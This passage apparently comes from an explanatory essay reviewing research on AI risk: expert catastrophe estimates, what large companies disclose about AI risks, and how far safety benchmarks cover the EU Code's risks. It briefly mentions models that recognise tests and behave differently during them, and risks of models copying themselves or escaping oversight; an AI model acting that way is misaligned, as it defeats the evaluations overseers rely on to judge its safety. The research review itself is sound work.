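These figures summarise the experts' beliefs and may well be too high. The experts specialise in AI risk and have no track record as forecasters. People who worry about AI may also have been more willing to take part, and each person rated the risks they work on. Saeri and colleagues consider the results consistent with forecasting platforms to within a factor of ten, but by that standard a 10% estimate would be consistent with a 1% forecast.

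The definition of catastrophic also covers very different events. One expert may have had a million deaths in mind and another a loss of $100 billion, so two risks with the same percentage may not be equally bad. The experts did not estimate the chance of at least one catastrophe, and it can't simply be calculated from their percentages because the risks overlap. An AI-assisted biological attack, for example, could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. If 18 risks each had an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be about 85% (1 − 0.9¹⁸). If the risks overlapped completely, the chance would be no higher than the largest single estimate, 21.5%.

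AI welfare was one of the listed risks, but the severity scale covered only harm to people, property, institutions and the environment. Experts therefore did not know how to rate AI welfare, and the researchers left it out of their main results.

### What 200 large companies acknowledge

In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) then checked which of the 24 risks large companies publicly acknowledge. Their sample was the world's 100 most valuable listed companies in December 2025, plus 100 drawn at random from the next 900. They collected 539 documents, including an annual report from every company, policies, sustainability reports and statements of AI principles.

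The team searched these for passages about AI and had a language model mark which risks each passage acknowledged. A person then checked the result for every company and risk. A company counted as acknowledging a risk if it recognised that the risk existed or was relevant, even if it described no response. The team emailed 173 of the companies to invite corrections, and 16 replied.

Of the top 100 companies, 32% acknowledged no AI risk, as did an estimated 62% of the top 1,000 (95% confidence interval 54% to 70%). Five risks made up over half of all acknowledgements among the top 100: discrimination (41% of companies), weapons and cyberattacks (35%), fraud and scams (29%), loss of privacy (26%) and the devaluation of human effort (25%). Only one of these is among the five risks the Delphi experts considered most severe.

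| Most severe risks, according to experts | Estimated chance of catastrophe by 2030, business as usual | Top 100 companies that acknowledge it |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 4% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 0% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 35% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 0% |
| False or misleading information | 12.8% | 16% |

Across all the rated risks, severity and acknowledgement were essentially unrelated. Their rank correlation was −0.16 on a scale from −1 to 1, but the confidence interval runs from −0.54 to 0.28, so a weak positive link remains possible. Vulnerability mattered more than severity, with companies more likely to acknowledge a risk if experts considered their sector vulnerable to it. Even where experts rated the sector "extremely vulnerable", companies failed to acknowledge the risk in 77% of cases.

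Companies write many of these documents for investors and tend to report what could hurt their own finances, such as fraud at a bank. Concentration of power mostly harms people outside the company, and a company that gains power through AI has little reason to describe that as a risk to its shareholders.

The Delphi experts considered developers of general-purpose AI among those most responsible for addressing nearly every risk. Of the 13 such developers in the top 100 companies, 11 (85%) acknowledged discrimination, but only two (15%) acknowledged misalignment, meaning AI that acts against human goals or values. The second figure probably understates how much attention developers pay to misalignment, because the sample leaves out OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, which were not publicly listed when the researchers drew it. The researchers also excluded documents about individual models, where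 developers often publish their tests for misalignment.

Disclosure is an imperfect sign of what a company knows or does, because a company may manage a risk well without mentioning it, or mention it and do nothing. Of the top 100 companies, 71 reported some measure against AI risks, but only 68 acknowledged any of the 24 risks, so at least three reported measures without acknowledging any of them. Even companies that did both rarely explained which measure addressed which risk, so an outsider can't tell whether the measures are adequate.

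### The same question with ten other categories

Jaworski and Sutton (2026), in *The AI Risk Observatory*, examined 9,821 annual reports published since 2020 by 1,362 UK-listed companies. They also used a language model to find and classify passages, but sorted the risks into ten categories of their own. The share of reports that mention AI as a risk rose from 2.8% in 2020 to 41.2% in 2025. Among the FTSE 100, the largest companies on the London market, it reached 68.6%. That is close to the 68% of the world's top 100 companies that acknowledged a risk, but the match is partly coincidence, because this study counts annual reports, while the other counts companies and draws on many kinds of document.

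Jaworski and Sutton also rated how informative the passages were. To count as substantive, a passage had to explain how the risk could arise and give concrete controls, named systems or measurable targets. Their example is a company that sets aside £5 million to bring three high-risk AI systems into line with the EU AI Act by a stated date. Only 4.3% of the 2025 reports met this standard. They rated each report by its most common kind of risk passage, which is somewhat harsh because one detailed passage among several vague ones did not count. Most of the other reports that mentioned AI risk named an area of risk without explaining how it could cause harm or what the company was doing about it.

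The choice of categories changes which risks appear neglected, and similar headings can cover different risks. "Strategic/Competitive" is the Observatory's most common category, at 27.4% of reports in 2025, and includes the ordinary business concern that rivals will make better use of AI. The Repository's "competitive dynamics" refers to developers racing ahead at the expense of safety, which none of the top 100 companies acknowledged.

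Each scheme also shows something that the other misses. The Observatory has no category for misalignment or concentration of power, so it cannot show that companies leave them out. Jaworski and Sutton checked their ten categories by letting a model label 100 risk passages freely, and every label fitted one of the categories. But the passages came from annual reports, so the check could not find risks that companies never mention.

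On the other hand, the Observatory has a category for suppliers, which 12.2% of reports mention as a source of AI risk, and it counts the AI vendors that companies name. Microsoft appears in 98 of the 2025 reports, and Google is second with 47. Counting across reports can show that many firms depend on the same vendor, which no single company's report could show. The Repository has 24 headings but no heading for dependence on a supplier, the dependence that turned the faulty update in the loan example into a credit shock.

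Small differences between categories deserve little weight in either study. Both measured how far people or models assigned the same labels, using Jaccard similarity:

similarity = labels that both assign ÷ labels that either assigns

The labels chosen by the Observatory's model and its single human annotator had an average similarity of 0.33 on the ten risk categories. Two readers would get this score if one labeled a passage "cybersecurity" and "regulatory" and the other labeled it "cybersecurity" and "workforce", because they share one label of three. In the study of 200 companies, pairs of human coders averaged between 0.48 and 0.64 with the Repository's categories. This is some of the first evidence on how consistently people apply those categories, and it suggests that they often disagree about the label even when they agree that a passage describes a risk.

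Both studies support the broad finding that many large companies say little or nothing specific about AI risks, but the ranking of those risks depends on the categories and the documents used. Someone could separate these two effects by sorting the same passages with both sets of categories. This would be fairly easy, because Jaworski and Sutton have published all 24,189 of their passages.

### How far tests cover the risks in the EU Code

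Testing models for a risk is another sign of attention to it. The tests are often benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks with a fixed way of scoring the answers. Vanschoren (2025), in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reviewed benchmarks for the four risks that every signatory of the EU's Code of Practice must assess. Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025), in *Bench-2-CoP*, used a language model to label 194,955 questions from six well-known benchmarks with the capabilities and tendencies named in the Code that each one tests, then linked those to the four risks. Their results look very different from Vanschoren's.

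| Risk in the Code | Vanschoren's view of the benchmarks | Share of questions, *Bench-2-CoP* | Questions on the most closely related capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Quite mature | 0.8% | 31 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Several efforts under way | 1.7% | 17 |
| Harmful manipulation | Early stage | 88.2% | 642 |
| Loss of control | Early stage | 0.4% | 0 on evading human oversight |

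The high figure for manipulation is misleading because Prandi and colleagues treated a tendency to make false statements as part of manipulation, and most factual questions as tests of that tendency. A wrong answer to a school chemistry question would therefore count as evidence about manipulation. Only 642 questions, or 0.3%, test whether a model can manipulate, persuade or deceive.

The zeros come largely from the choice of benchmarks. Nearly 60% of the questions are from MMLU, a collection of academic and professional exam questions, and another 30% are from a test of social bias. Nobody would expect either to show whether a model can copy itself or escape oversight. Prandi and colleagues found that OpenAI and Anthropic also use biosecurity tests from the organisation SecureBio, but did not include these in the count. Their study shows that common general benchmarks are poor evidence about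 severe risks, which matters if a company cites its scores on them as a sign of safety. It does not show that no tests for those risks exist.

In a newer count, *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) found tests for all four risks. They sorted 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks by risk and ran them on 18 models. They used the Repository to link each benchmark to a harm and each harm to a risk in the Code. Because they picked benchmarks that suited the four risks, their count shows that such tests exist but not how often developers use them. They describe coverage as uneven and acknowledge that experts could reasonably link the benchmarks to the risks differently.

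Manipulation was especially hard to test. Models may have seen public benchmark questions during training, so the team reworded the questions or placed them in realistic scenarios. A person then judged whether a sample of the new versions still tested the same harm. In that sample, 96% of the loss-of-control questions did, compared with 67% of the manipulation questions. This fits Hugging Face's objection that manipulation depends heavily on context.

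*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks and finds that 170 test only predefined risks in predefined ways. Two are designed to find unanticipated kinds of failure, and only 72 list the risks they leave out. A category missing from a list of risks can therefore also be missing from the tests that people build from that list.

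Interactions remain hard to test. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) covers 40 benchmarks, nine of which focus on risks from several agents working together, but none of them tests how a failure spreads from one agent to another in live use. Even good tests can mislead. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models increasingly recognise tests and may behave differently during them, and benchmarks fail to capture risks from new kinds of use.

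Developers also don't always report results when a test exists. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared 186 developer reports published at model release with 248 later sources, mostly by outsiders. Developers reported little about social impacts, and their reporting on bias and environmental impact was declining. Outsiders did more on bias and harmful content, but they lack data that only the developer has, such as how much energy its computers used.

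### Visible neglect or boxes to tick

A hopeful reading of these studies is that taxonomies show which risks companies neglect. Without a shared list, nobody could have shown that 41 of the top 100 companies mention discrimination and none mentions concentration of power. Regulators can use such results to decide what companies must disclose. Saeri and colleagues cite a precedent in climate policy. After the UK required listed companies to report their greenhouse gas emissions, those companies cut their emissions by about 8% relative to similar companies elsewhere in Europe.

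Rules could also change what developers report about AI. In interviews with Reuel and colleagues, developers indicated that reporting on social impacts gets low priority unless it helps sell the product or comply with a rule.

A sceptic could argue that organisations will treat a list of categories as a box-ticking exercise. The share of UK annual reports that mention AI risk roughly quadrupled between 2023 and 2025, but only about a tenth of those reports counted as substantive in each year. A rule that only required companies to name risks would probably lead to more vague mentions. The climate precedent is also weaker than it looks, because anyone can compare tonnes of emissions from year to year, but there is no such measure for a statement that AI may be biased.

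Jaworski and Sutton warn that companies may be vague because they fear lawsuits if they are specific, have not yet worked out how to manage AI risks, or regard an annual report as the wrong place for detail. A disclosure rule would help most with the fear of lawsuits, but it would not give a company a process for managing AI risks if it has none.

Companies that don't mention a risk aren't necessarily neglecting it. A supermarket may have no reason to discuss AI welfare, and concentration of power may be a matter for governments more than for individual companies. The Delphi experts assigned governments, regulators and standards bodies a large share of the responsibility for most risks. But the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Governance Map*, which covers about 1,000 documents, suggests that lawmakers neglect some of the same risks. Concentration of power, multi-agent risks and environmental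 harm are among those that the fewest documents cover. Most of the documents are American, so lawmakers elsewhere may have different priorities, and many are only proposals. A language model classified the documents, and it misapplied the category "governance failure" so badly that the project's team set that result aside.

A disclosure rule could be designed to make box-ticking harder. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri and colleagues propose that all large companies report on a small common set of risks, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks. Each company would add the risks its sector is vulnerable to and those that come with its role as a developer, supplier or user of AI. It would also have to state which measure addresses which risk. The main existing scheme, the voluntary Hiroshima AI Process framework, does not require this. Under the version released in May 2026, a company can describe its risk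 management at length without naming any AI risk it faces.

This proposal seems better than a list of categories alone, because linking measures to risks would give outsiders something specific to check. The evidence that disclosure changes behaviour is about emissions, and nobody has yet shown the same effect for AI risks.

The proposed rule could also miss the danger in the loan example. Every bank could report honestly on cyberattacks and fraud, with a sensible precaution for each, and the regulator would still not know that most of them use the same lending model. The regulator would find out only if the form included a question about who supplies each bank's model.
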